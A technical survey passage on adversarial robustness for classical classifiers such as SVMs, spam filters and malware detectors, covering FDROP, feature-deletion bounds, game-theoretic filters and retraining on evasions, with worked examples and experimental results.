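The robust objective contains a maximisation inside a minimisation. Listing every possible deletion is impractical, because there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to delete 50 of the 784 pixels in a small image. Globerson and Roweis turned the problem into a single minimisation in three steps.

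The first step is to write the attacker's choice as a linear problem. Let αⱼ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 if not. Then s is the maximum of Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ when the αⱼ add up to K. Allowing fractional deletions, with each αⱼ between 0 and 1, doesn't raise this maximum. Shifting part of a deletion from a feature with a smaller contribution to one with a larger contribution never lowers the total, so some optimal solution uses only whole deletions.

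The second step replaces this maximisation with its dual, a minimisation that has the same value:

s = min (Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ), subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ for every feature j.

To see why the values agree, take any z and v that satisfy the constraints. Then Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ ≤ Σⱼ αⱼ(z + vⱼ) ≤ Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ, so the dual objective is never less than the amount the attacker removes. It equals that amount when z is the K-th largest contribution and each vⱼ is the larger of cⱼ − z and zero.

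The uneven weights in the table give the contributions (1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). With K = 1, setting z = 0.1 and v = (1.6, 0, 0, 0) gives 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7, the amount found before. Setting z = 0 requires v = (1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and gives 2.0, and setting z = 2 also gives 2.0. The minimum is 1.7, so the hinge loss is 1 − 2 + 1.7 = 0.7.

In the last step the two minimisations merge, because a solver can choose w, z and v together. The result is the program that Globerson and Roweis call FDROP:

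minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to, for every point i and feature j,

- ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

The objective is convex and quadratic, and the constraints are linear, so standard software finds the global optimum in polynomial time. The original form contains products of αⱼ and wⱼ that could have made the problem non-convex, but the dual does not.

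Unlike the verbal description, the formula makes the attacker delete exactly K features, even when some of those deletions raise the margin. Adding the constraint zᵢ ≥ 0 would let the attacker delete up to K. The two versions hardly differ for text, since most words are absent from any one message and deleting an absent word changes nothing.

FDROP's robustness requires a separate variable vᵢⱼ for each of the d features at each of the n training points, so it has on the order of nd variables, compared with n + d for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for n and d of around a thousand.

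The dual of the whole program shows what robust training does to the data. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. FDROP's is a weighted sum of partly deleted ones:

w = Σᵢ yᵢaᵢ xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ),

where ∘ multiplies feature by feature, aᵢ lies between 0 and C, and the entries of λᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. For the point (3, 1, 1, 1), λ is (25/28, 1/28, 1/28, 1/28), as if the attacker deleted the first feature 25 times out of 28 and each of the others once. The deletions also rule out the usual way of giving an SVM a curved boundary. That method, the kernel trick, needs only the dot products between training points, but deleting features changes those products. Globerson and Roweis left the extension open.

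### When the same features vanish everywhere

FDROP lets the attacker delete a different set of features from each point. This fits a spammer who rewrites each message, but not the examples that motivated the method. A dead pixel is missing from every photograph, and a word that goes out of fashion disappears from all mail at about the same time.

Globerson and Roweis also formulated this uniform case, in which the attacker deletes the same K features from all points. It is less pessimistic than letting the attacker choose features separately for each point. Suppose two points with label +1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are (1, 1), and K = 1. An attacker who can choose separately deletes the only nonzero feature of each point, for a total hinge loss of 2. If the same feature must be deleted from both, only one point is affected and the total is 1.

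The uniform problem is still convex in w, because the total loss for any fixed set of deleted features is a convex function of the weights, and the largest of several convex functions is convex too. The difficulty is finding the set of deletions that does the most harm. In FDROP, the attacker sorts the contributions for each point and takes the K largest. In the uniform case, a deletion that does great harm to one point may do none to another, so the best choice depends on all the points together. Adding up each feature's contributions over the data set doesn't give the answer, because the hinge loss doesn't change when a margin falls but stays above 1. Globerson and Roweis knew of no efficient general method. Trying every set works when K is small, but their experiments often needed a K of around 10, and there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 57.

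FDROP still protects against uniform deletion, where the same features are removed from every point, because it allows for every deletion a uniform attacker could choose. It may protect against more than it needs to, which would lower its accuracy on the deletions that really happen. FDROP assumes that the attacker treats each point separately, and this assumption makes the method computable even when the actual deletions are uniform.

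### What the 2006 experiments tested

Globerson and Roweis began with an artificial problem in which they knew which feature mattered most. Each input had 20 features. The first had a weight of 5 in the rule that generated the labels, and the others had a weight of −2. At test time they deleted the first feature with a probability varied from 0 to 1. The error rate of an SVM rose with this probability, while the error rate of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.

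They then used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They chose the 12 hardest pairs of digits, those on which an SVM's error rate was above 5%, and trained on only 50 images of each digit. They deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each of the 300 images in a test set, and repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels. The worst-case deletions also looked sensible in pictures, where removing the 50 pixels with the largest contributions made a five look like a three and an eight look like a five.

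For spam, Globerson and Roweis used two datasets. SpamBase is a public set of 4,601 messages described by 57 features. The other set held 5,000 messages from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, described by 185 terms. The training sets again had only 50 examples. On SpamBase, FDROP did better than the SVM even when nothing was deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggested that the SVM had overfitted its 50 messages, or that the mail had changed over time. On the private mailbox, FDROP did better than the SVM up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither method did better than labelling every message legitimate.

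These results support the claim that preparing for a few worst-case deletions helps a classifier trained on little data to cope with many random ones, but they don't show that FDROP withstands an attacker. Globerson and Roweis deleted the test features at random, whereas the training method prepares for someone who picks the most damaging ones. They also tuned K separately for each pair of digits and each number of deleted pixels, using 200 held-out examples with the same deletions as the test set. The comparison with the SVM was fair because it got the same held-out data, but a real defender rarely knows how many features will go missing. The best K was far below the number of pixels deleted, as one would expect when most random deletions hit pixels of little importance.

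The attack model also excludes adding good words to a message, the most effective trick of the previous years. Adding words changes features from 0 to 1, and FDROP allows only changes to 0.

### Larger problems and other kinds of change

Two years later Globerson and Roweis, now with Choon Hui Teo and Alex Smola, returned to the method in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. They wanted to train on 4,000 emails with a vocabulary of 206,908 words, for which FDROP would have needed more than 800 million variables. They used a bundle method instead, which never writes the variables out:

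1. With the current weights, find the K largest contributions in each training point and delete those features.
2. Compute the total loss on the deleted points and its slope. Because the loss is convex, the plane with this value and slope never rises above the true loss, whatever the weights.
3. Choose new weights by minimising ½‖w‖² plus C times the highest of the planes collected so far (or zero, if that is higher).
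4. Stop when this lower bound is close enough to the true objective, and otherwise return to step 1.

Each round takes time proportional to nd, and in practice a few hundred rounds at most were enough. The procedure recomputes the attack on the training data whenever the weights change, as adversarial training later did for deep networks, but here the attack is exact and the procedure provably converges to the optimum.

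The emails came from a 2006 competition in which the training messages belonged to one inbox and the 7,500 test messages to three others. FDROP classified 86.63% of the test messages correctly, compared with 77.20% for an SVM. No one had deleted any words from the test mail, so FDROP did better because it coped better with the differences between people's mail. The best K on separate tuning data was 14. According to the chapter, the worst-case model may be too strong when nothing is missing or when training data is plentiful. In those cases, tuning can set K to 0, which gives an ordinary SVM.

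It also connects FDROP with separate research on teaching classifiers which changes don't matter. A handwritten 7, for example, is still a 7 after a small rotation or shift. One can represent such changes by surrounding each training point with virtual points, one for every permitted change, and measuring the margin at the worst one. In FDROP, the virtual points are all the versions of a training point with K features deleted. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola extended the idea to any kind of change for which an efficient algorithm can find the worst point. For a linear classifier, the training problem remains convex however complicated the changes are, because each virtual point is a fixed input and the loss is the largest of the losses at these points.

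One of their examples replaced deletion with scaling, so that the attacker could multiply a feature by any factor between a minimum and a maximum. On a spam-filtering task, this version did better than both FDROP and an SVM. The designer could now change the perturbation set without changing the rest of the method.

### Features that cost different amounts to delete

FDROP treats all features as equally easy to delete. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) gives each feature j a value vⱼ and lets the attacker delete any set whose total value is at most N. The value can stand for how informative a feature is or what it costs to obtain, such as the price of a medical test. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009) published a longer version under the same title, with full proofs and more experiments.

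Their training problem minimises the average of the losses ξᵢ. Let V(J) be the total value of a set of features J, and let P be the value that remains when the attacker spends the whole allowance. For every training point and every set J that the attacker could leave intact, the program requires

margin computed from the features in J ≥ V(J)/P − ξᵢ.

The required margin is about 1, as in FDROP, when the attacker deletes as much as possible, and higher when more features survive. For example, with four features of value 1 and N = 1, the classifier needs a margin of 1 after one deletion and 4/3 when nothing is missing.

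The number of possible sets J grows exponentially with the number of features, but relaxation and duality again reduce the problem to a manageable size. When every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the smaller program is exact. With other values, the attacker faces a knapsack problem like the spammer's in Dalvi's game. The relaxation then lets the attacker delete a fraction of one feature, so the program slightly overestimates the damage an attacker can do. Dekel and Shamir bound the resulting error.

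They also replaced FDROP's regulariser, a penalty on ‖w‖², with a cap on the absolute value of every weight at a constant C, which limits the ℓ∞ norm. Since no weight can exceed the cap, a large margin has to come from many features. An ℓ1 penalty, by contrast, favours classifiers that use few features, and such classifiers are easy to disable by deletion. With the cap and linear constraints, the whole problem is a linear program.

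An artificial example shows the danger of concentrated weights. Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 points with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and then added two features that were exact copies of the label. An SVM trained on these data made no errors when they removed one of the copies, but when they removed both, its error rate was 47.7%, almost as bad as guessing. Their own method had an error rate of 22%, close to the minimum of about 20% set by the random flips. The example favours their method, because they set the values and N so that the attacker could delete exactly those two features.

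### A Perceptron that trains on attacked points

The linear program still has on the order of nd variables, and on MNIST it needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory. Dekel and Shamir therefore gave a second algorithm based on the Perceptron, a method from 1958 that goes through the training points one at a time and corrects the weights as it goes. Their version starts with all weights at zero and does the following for each point:

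1. Delete the affordable set of features that causes the largest loss under the current weights.
2. If the loss is positive, add a small multiple of yⱼxⱼ to the weight of each surviving feature, where yⱼ is simply the point's label y, and leave the weights of deleted features alone.
3. Reset any weight above C to C, and any weight below −C to −C.

The final classifier uses the average of all the weight vectors produced during training. The algorithm needs to hold only one training point in memory at a time.

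Both algorithms come with a bound on the risk, here the probability that a new point has some affordable deletion that makes the classifier wrong. Globerson and Roweis had offered no such guarantee. For the linear program, Dekel and colleagues count the training points on which some affordable deletion pushes the margin below κV(J)/P, for a chosen κ > 0. If there are none, then with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most

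1 − e^(−β/(n−1)), where β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(4PC/(κvⱼ), 1).

The bound assumes that feature values lie between −1 and 1, that b is zero, and that training and test points come from the same distribution before the attacker acts. For 57 features of value 1, as many as in SpamBase, with N = 7, C = κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.6% with 4,600 training messages. With 50, the number used in the 2006 experiments, it is 99.8%, which guarantees practically nothing. The sum in β has one term per feature, so the bound is useful only when there are many more training examples than features.

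The Perceptron's expected worst-case loss exceeds that of the best weights within the cap by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n.

### Tests against an attacker who chooses

Dekel and Shamir first repeated the 2006 protocol of random deletions and 50 training examples, on SpamBase and on the digits 4 and 7. Their linear program made clearly fewer errors than both FDROP and an SVM. They then added the missing test, against an attacker who knows the weights. This attacker ranks the features of each test point by contribution per unit of value, y·wⱼ·xⱼ/vⱼ, and deletes, in that order, every helpful feature that the remaining allowance covers. When all values are equal, this is the most damaging attack possible. When they are unequal, the attacker may miss a better combination, as did the spammer who bought words in order of gain per unit of cost.

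The 2009 version compared both new algorithms with an SVM and with FDROP, trained by the faster method of Teo and colleagues. It also included a second attack, which replaced the chosen features with random noise instead of zeros. The outcomes for the new algorithms were:

| Data | Features | Deletion, compared with SVM | Deletion, compared with FDROP | Noise, compared with SVM | Noise, compared with FDROP |
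|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast tumours | 10 | better | equal | equal | equal |
| SpamBase | 57 | better | equal | better | equal |
| USPS digits | 256 | better | better | better | better |
| MNIST digits | 784 | better | better | better | better |

FDROP also did better than the SVM on the tumour data when the attacker chose which features to delete, a kind of evidence the 2006 experiments hadn't provided. Dekel and colleagues attribute their method's advantage on digits to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a classifier that spreads its weight widely can still use the remaining pixels when the attacker removes the most informative ones. On the datasets with only 10 or 57 features, there was little room to improve on FDROP.

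The results on MNIST depend heavily on how much of the attacker's allowance each pixel uses up when deleted. When all pixels had a value of 1, even a small allowance let the attacker completely defeat every classifier tested, including the new ones. In the reported tests, Dekel and colleagues instead set each pixel's value by how much information it carried about the label, so deleting the most useful pixels used up the most allowance. Their justification was that an engineer could use more reliable sensors for the important pixels. That is reasonable for hardware faults, but an attacker who edits image files can delete a central pixel as easily as one in the corner. The equal-value result applies to that attacker, and there none of the methods protected the digits.

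For spam, Dekel and colleagues claimed only that a robust filter lasts longer. If spammers spoil one feature after another, the defender eventually has to design new features and retrain, but spreading the weight over many features delays this.

### When the attacker also chooses the values

The noise attack is limited because the attacker chooses which features to corrupt but not their new values, which are random, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose the attacker corrupts 100 features, each with a weight of at most 1 and noise between −1 and 1 that averages zero. By the bound that Dekel and colleagues use, the noise lowers the margin by more than about 24.5 at most 5% of the time. An attacker who could choose the values within the same range could lower it by 100. With no limit on the values, the attacker could lower it that much by changing a single feature.

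*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) used voting to handle corrupted features that could take any value. In the simplest version, the defender divides the features into separate groups and trains one classifier on each. For example, 900 features might be split among nine classifiers that read 100 each. A corrupted feature can spoil only one vote, however extreme its value. Moving one vote from the right label to a wrong one reduces the lead by two, so the right label still wins if its lead was more than twice the number of corrupted features.

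The defender can measure these leads on clean test data. In one experiment, 25 classifiers voted on whether a printed Arial character was italic. Their error rate was about 6% on 5,248 clean test examples. Given the leads, it would be at most about 10% if an attacker corrupted any five features of each example. The method needs features redundant enough for each small group to classify well alone. To tolerate twice as many corrupted features, the defender has to make the groups about half as large.

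### Training for average deletions

Many features go missing without an attacker deleting them. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014), a longer version of a 2013 paper, van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues objected that the worst case is very unlikely in practice and that methods designed for it are complex, slow and tied to particular kinds of corruption. They instead minimised the expected loss under random corruption.

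In the first example of this section, the four features have weights (1.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If one feature is deleted at random, the hinge loss is 0.7 when it is the first feature and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.175. An attacker always deletes the first feature, causing a loss of 0.7. Average-case training therefore penalizes uneven weights less, and it will leave the classifier reliant on one feature if that feature is useful enough and rarely missing.

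One could train for random deletion by making many corrupted copies of every training point. Van der Maaten and colleagues showed that for some losses a formula gives the result of using infinitely many copies. Suppose each feature is set to zero with probability q, independently of the others, and is otherwise multiplied by 1/(1 − q) so that its average value stays the same. The expected squared loss is then

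(w·x − y)² + (q/(1 − q)) · Σⱼ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term accounts for uncertainty about the score by penalising large weights on features with large values. With it, training on infinitely many copies takes about as much computation as training on the original data. For the exponential loss e^(−y(w·x)), the expectation over all 2^d deletion patterns is a product of d simple factors, because features are deleted independently. The cross-entropy loss has no such exact formula, so van der Maaten and colleagues minimised approximations or upper bounds.

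Random deletion in training also improved accuracy when nothing was missing at test time. On Amazon product reviews, it reduced test errors by up to 22% and worked best when q was as high as 0.8 or 0.9. Van der Maaten and colleagues attribute this to the small share of words in a review that express an opinion.

They also tested the method on MNIST images with deleted pixels and found it more robust than ordinary training. But they again deleted the pixels at random and tuned q separately for each deletion rate on images with the same rate, so the test matched the assumption behind their training. It didn't measure robustness to an attacker who chooses the pixels. Many real failures fit neither case. In Dekel and Shamir's medical example, a patient's insurance may exclude a whole set of tests, and a contaminated blood sample spoils several results at once. No one has picked those features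 to cause a wrong diagnosis, but they go missing together, while the formulas for random deletion assume that features go missing independently.

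## Robust optimisation and game theory for classical classifiers, 2009–2018

FDROP gives the attacker a separate allowance for every data point. Xu and colleagues proved that if all the training points share one allowance instead, preparing for the worst case is equivalent to training an ordinary SVM with a norm penalty.

Suppose that no linear classifier labels all n training points correctly, and that an adversary may disturb the points by any amounts whose sizes add up to at most c. Then, for every choice of w and b,

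worst total hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖∗.

The right-hand side is an SVM's ordinary training loss plus a norm penalty of strength c. (SVMs usually penalise the squared norm, but this only changes which penalty strength gives which classifier.)

The proof starts from the fact that a disturbance of size s lowers a point's margin by at most s‖w‖∗, and so raises its hinge loss by at most the same amount. Disturbances of total size c therefore raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖∗. To reach this limit, the adversary disturbs only one point that the classifier already gets wrong. Such a point must exist because no linear classifier gets them all right. Its hinge loss is already positive, so every unit of lost margin adds a unit of loss, and a disturbance of size c can raise the total by exactly c‖w‖∗.

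The result also holds if the adversary can disturb only one point, as long as the defender doesn't know which. Any norm can be used to limit the size of the disturbances. More generally, they can come from any bounded set that contains zero and lets the adversary push equally far in opposite directions.

With a separate allowance of ε for each point, the penalty moves inside the hinge:

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗).

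The example below compares the two for five training points when ‖w‖∗, c and ε are all 1.

| Margin before the attack | Hinge loss, no attack | Hinge loss, shared allowance of 1 | Hinge loss, allowance of 1 for each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |

### What the equivalence explains about regularisation

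People usually justify a norm penalty as a way to keep the classifier simple. Xu and colleagues justify it instead by arguing that new data resemble slightly disturbed copies of the training data. With enough examples, almost every test point can be paired with its own nearby training point of the same label, and the penalty covers the small differences between them. They used this argument in a new proof that SVMs generalise. It also suggests matching the norm to the way the data vary, since an ℓ2 penalty suits disturbances that are equally likely in every direction.

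For an SVM with a curved boundary, the same equivalence holds for disturbances in the kernel's feature space, where the boundary is linear. But some common kernels can separate any training set, and the penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage, because the adversary may have to use part of the allowed disturbance on points with large margins, where it has no effect.

The theorem guarantees much less against an attacker at test time. With 10,000 training messages and c = 10, the average disturbance is 0.001 per message. A spammer who can change every message by 0.5 corresponds to a shared allowance of 5,000. A penalty that strong accounts for the spammer's attack, since separate allowances of ε always fit inside a shared allowance of nε. But it also counts damage to messages that the attack can't push below a margin of 1. In the table, the penalty would add 5 to the loss, while the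 attack adds only 2.5.

### A filter that moves first

Worst-case training assumes the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss, but a spammer wants mail delivered and doesn't care about the filter's loss as such. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore gave the two sides separate goals. They modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The defender commits to a filter, and the sender then changes the mail.

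With all messages weighted equally, the defender chooses w to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖w‖²,

where L is the defender's loss and the altered messages x′ᵢ are those that minimise the sender's cost,

(1/n) Σᵢ [ M(w·x′ᵢ) + (r/2)‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖² ].

M is the sender's loss from a high spam score, and r is the penalty for changing a message. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another optimisation among its constraints. Such problems are NP-hard even when all their objectives and constraints are linear.

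Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by letting features take any value and requiring M to be smooth and convex. Setting the derivative of the sender's cost to zero then shows that the best response always lies along the weight vector:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −M′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²)/r.

The sender's decision about each message reduces to one number, τᵢ, and the inner optimisation becomes one equation per message. Standard software can search for w and all the τᵢ together by solving a series of quadratic approximations, although it may find only a local optimum. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders, honest and abusive, as one player, but that player's objective is a sum over messages, so the response to the filter is still computed independently for each message.

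The choice of M determines the kind of filter. If M is the score itself, τᵢ is −1/r and every message's score falls by ‖w‖²/r, which is 0.5 for w = (3, −1, 2) and r = 28. The defender's problem then becomes an SVM that requires a margin of 1.5 from spam and 0.5 from legitimate mail. The logistic loss M(z) = log(1 + e^z) is more realistic because it is nearly flat at low scores, so honest senders have little reason to change their messages. With r = 4, the modelled sender added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for legitimate messages.

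Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four collections of email, about 481,000 messages in all. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest mail, and tested it on later mail in 20 successive batches per collection. Their measure was the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that really is spam. The table counts the batches in which the logistic version did significantly better or worse than another method:

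| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg game with a worst-case sender | 48 | 9 |
| SVM trained against scaled features | 30 | 18 |
| game in which both sides move at once | 16 | 14 |

Modelling the sender as having realistic goals helped more than assuming the worst. The game in which the defender moves first did only slightly better than the game with simultaneous moves. No method had much of an advantage on one collection that covered only about three months. On the collection where Brückner and Scheffer varied the amount of training data, the gains shrank as that amount grew.

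These messages came from real spammers, who were responding to the filters of their own day and had never encountered those in the experiment. The results therefore show that game-trained filters lose accuracy more slowly over time, but not how well they would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

### Guessing how far the attacker will go

The parameter r in the sender's cost function and the size of a perturbation set are both guesses. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of wrong guesses like these. They built SVMs against two kinds of attacker, both able to change only malicious examples.

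A free-range attacker can move each feature a fraction C of the way towards either end of its normal range. A restrained attacker moves each feature towards its value in a typical legitimate example, because changing a message too much would spoil it. If a feature has value x and the target value is t, the attacker may cover at most this fraction of the distance:

A · (1 − B · |t − x| / (|x| + |t|)).

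A and B lie between 0 and 1. A higher A means a bolder attacker, and a higher B a more cautious one. With A = B = 1, the attacker can move a feature with a value of 1 and a target of 3 as far as 2, half the distance. Lowering B to 0.5 lets the attacker move it as far as 2.5.

As with FDROP, duality turns the attacker's problem into a minimisation, and training becomes a single convex quadratic program.

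Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested the classifiers with an attack that matched neither model. They moved every malicious test example a fixed fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. These are the accuracies on SpamBase and on a collection of web pages. The free-range SVM used C = 0.5. The restrained SVM used A = 1 and B = 0.5 on SpamBase, and A = 0.5 and B = 1 on the web pages.

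| Data | Classifier | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| email | ordinary SVM | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| email | free-range SVM | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| email | restrained SVM | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| web pages | ordinary SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| web pages | free-range SVM | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| web pages | restrained SVM | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

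On email, a rough guess about the attack was good enough. Both robust SVMs lost about one point of accuracy without an attack and gained about 12 under the strongest attack shown. On web pages, where the two classes lie closer together, preparing for a free-range attacker lowered accuracy by 19 points when there was no attack. At C = 0.7 or more, accuracy was 60.6% regardless of the attack, as one would expect if the classifier gave every page the same label.

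Underestimating the attacker can be worse than overestimating it. On artificial data with well-separated classes, a restrained SVM that expected a mild attack had 100% accuracy when there was no attack, but only 50.5% when the malicious points moved 70% of the way. One that expected a severe attack stayed at about 88% in both cases. Zhou and colleagues advise starting from attacks that experts consider plausible and raising the assumed strength until accuracy begins to fall. But their test attack doesn't use the classifier's weights, so a white-box attacker with the same freedom could do more damage.

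### Attackers who swap one feature for another

A defender can also misjudge which changes are easy for an attacker. Lowd and Meek's cost function adds up the changed features, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition, though it makes little difference to the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, grouped features that can stand in for each other, such as synonyms or misspellings, and assigned no cost to swaps within a group. This greatly lowered the cost of simulated attacks on a filter for the Enron email collection, and larger groups lowered it further.

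Feature selection is risky when attackers can freely replace words with synonyms. Designers often keep only the most informative words to save computation and help prevent overfitting. Suppose a filter gives "money" a weight of 2 and drops "cash" because it is rarer. Replacing "money" with "cash" then lowers a message's score by 2. If the filter had kept "cash" with a weight of 1.8, the swap would lower the score by only 0.2.

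Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and then attacked them. The classifiers usually needed more words to reach their lowest error under attack than without one, even when the attacker's word swaps were fully penalised. Unpenalised swaps raised the error further.

Their simplest remedy was to merge each group into one feature that records whether any of its words occurs. On the Enron mail, this often beat both of Brückner and Scheffer's main filters, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The defender must also list the substitutes in advance.

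The more ambitious remedy was to solve the game with the attacker's true costs. Each spam message in the training data represents an attacker who would like to send exactly that message. As in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attacker sends the cheapest version that gets through, or the original if every disguise costs too much. Since there are far too many possible versions to write down, Li and Vorobeychik build the list as they go:

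1. Group the spam messages into 100 clusters and let the average of each cluster stand for one attacker.
2. Start with a few random attack messages.
3. Choose the weights that minimise the hinge loss plus an ℓ1 penalty, given that each attacker picks the best option on the list. This is a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record the attackers' choices.
4. Search for each attacker's best response to the new filter, using an extended version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm, and add it to the list.
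5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list stops growing.

Constraint generation adds constraints only when an attack makes them relevant. The resulting filter had a lower error than an SVM and both of Brückner and Scheffer's filters on all three datasets. It also used more features as the attacker became stronger, although the ℓ1 penalty favours using few. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the simulated attackers followed exactly the assumptions built into it, not those built into its rivals.

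### Retraining on evasions

The integer program works only for linear classifiers and scales poorly. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, offered a simpler procedure, RAD, that works with any learning algorithm and any attack that a program can simulate:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compute how the attacker would alter each malicious training example to evade it.
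3. Add the altered examples to the training data, labelled as malicious, and keep those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the attacks produce nothing new.

When the loop stops, the training data already contain the attacker's best response to the final classifier. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the training data, which RAD minimises, is an upper bound on the loss under attack. The loop must stop if the number of possible inputs is finite, and in the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds. In tests on spam and handwritten digits, RAD did nearly as well as the integer program and handled much larger problems.

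The guarantee depends on finding the attacker's best response. For many classifiers, Li and Vorobeychik had to use a greedy search that changes one feature at a time and can stop at a local optimum. Restarting the search from several random points usually helped, but a classifier trained on weak attacks may still fail against better ones.

Both methods also assume that the defender knows how the attacker will behave. The 2018 experiments suggest that moderate errors in the attacker model do little harm, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found for email. Omitting an entire kind of change, such as replacing words with synonyms, is more dangerous because training then does not prepare the classifier for it. Even a complete list of feature changes may not match what an attacker can do to a real object. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) distinguish attacks that edit feature values directly from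 attacks that modify an actual file, such as a PDF, and a cost function that suits one kind of attack may not suit the other.

### Choosing a classifier at random

A fixed filter gives the same answer every time it sees the same message, so a spammer who finds one evasion can keep using it. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, considered a defender who has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Say the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses the first with probability p. An attack built to evade the first classifier always works when the defender uses that one, and works with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the other. Its overall chance of success is

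p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ).

Since the attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more, the best defence is to use each half the time, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2.

This is a small gain when both classifiers are good. If each is wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 10%, and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Two poor classifiers would disagree more often and stop more attacks, but they would also make more mistakes on ordinary mail, and Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend them. An attacker who knows both classifiers can look for an input that evades both, and randomising doesn't help against such an input. A spammer may also be able to send the same message again and hope that the other classifier handles it.

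If the attacker can't choose particular inputs and disrupts many at once, randomising rarely helps, and the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier.

### Bounded weights and hardened trees

Capping the weights of a linear classifier requires knowing less about the attacker. If every feature is either present or absent and no weight is larger than u in magnitude, each change lowers the score by at most u. With a cap of 0.5, an attacker must change at least six features to get a malicious program with a score of 3 past the detector, whichever features are easiest to change. Dekel and Shamir had used such a cap to defend against feature deletion.

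Demontis and colleagues applied the idea to Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Their version, Sec-SVM, spread the weights more evenly and increased the number of changes needed to evade detection about tenfold. They also disguised malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code. DexGuard's most effective option encrypted parts of the code but left the features from the app's manifest (the file that lists its permissions and components) untouched, and Drebin still detected the malware well.

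In principle, the cap can reduce ordinary accuracy, because it stops the detector from relying heavily on a feature that really is decisive. The size of the loss depends on how many other features carry the same information. If a program can make the changes automatically, an attacker who needs ten times as many doesn't have to do ten times as much work.

Many practical detectors are nonlinear ensembles of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature exceeds some threshold, and outputs a number. The ensemble adds up or averages these numbers. Its output stays flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so an attacker can't follow a slope towards the boundary. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, showed that this gives little protection. They found the smallest evading change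 exactly with a mixed-integer program, and devised a faster approximate search that computes how small changes to an input affect the output. On handwritten digits, boosted trees and random forests, the two common types of ensemble, were both extremely easy to evade.

Boosting builds an ensemble in rounds, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened the boosted trees by adding fresh evading examples to the training data in every round, and report that this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary digits. Like RAD, their method prepares the classifier only for the evasions that its search finds. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, account for the attacker while growing each tree, by choosing every split to minimise the loss under attack. On three public datasets, their ensembles remained accurate and were almost unaffected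 by the attacks in their threat model.

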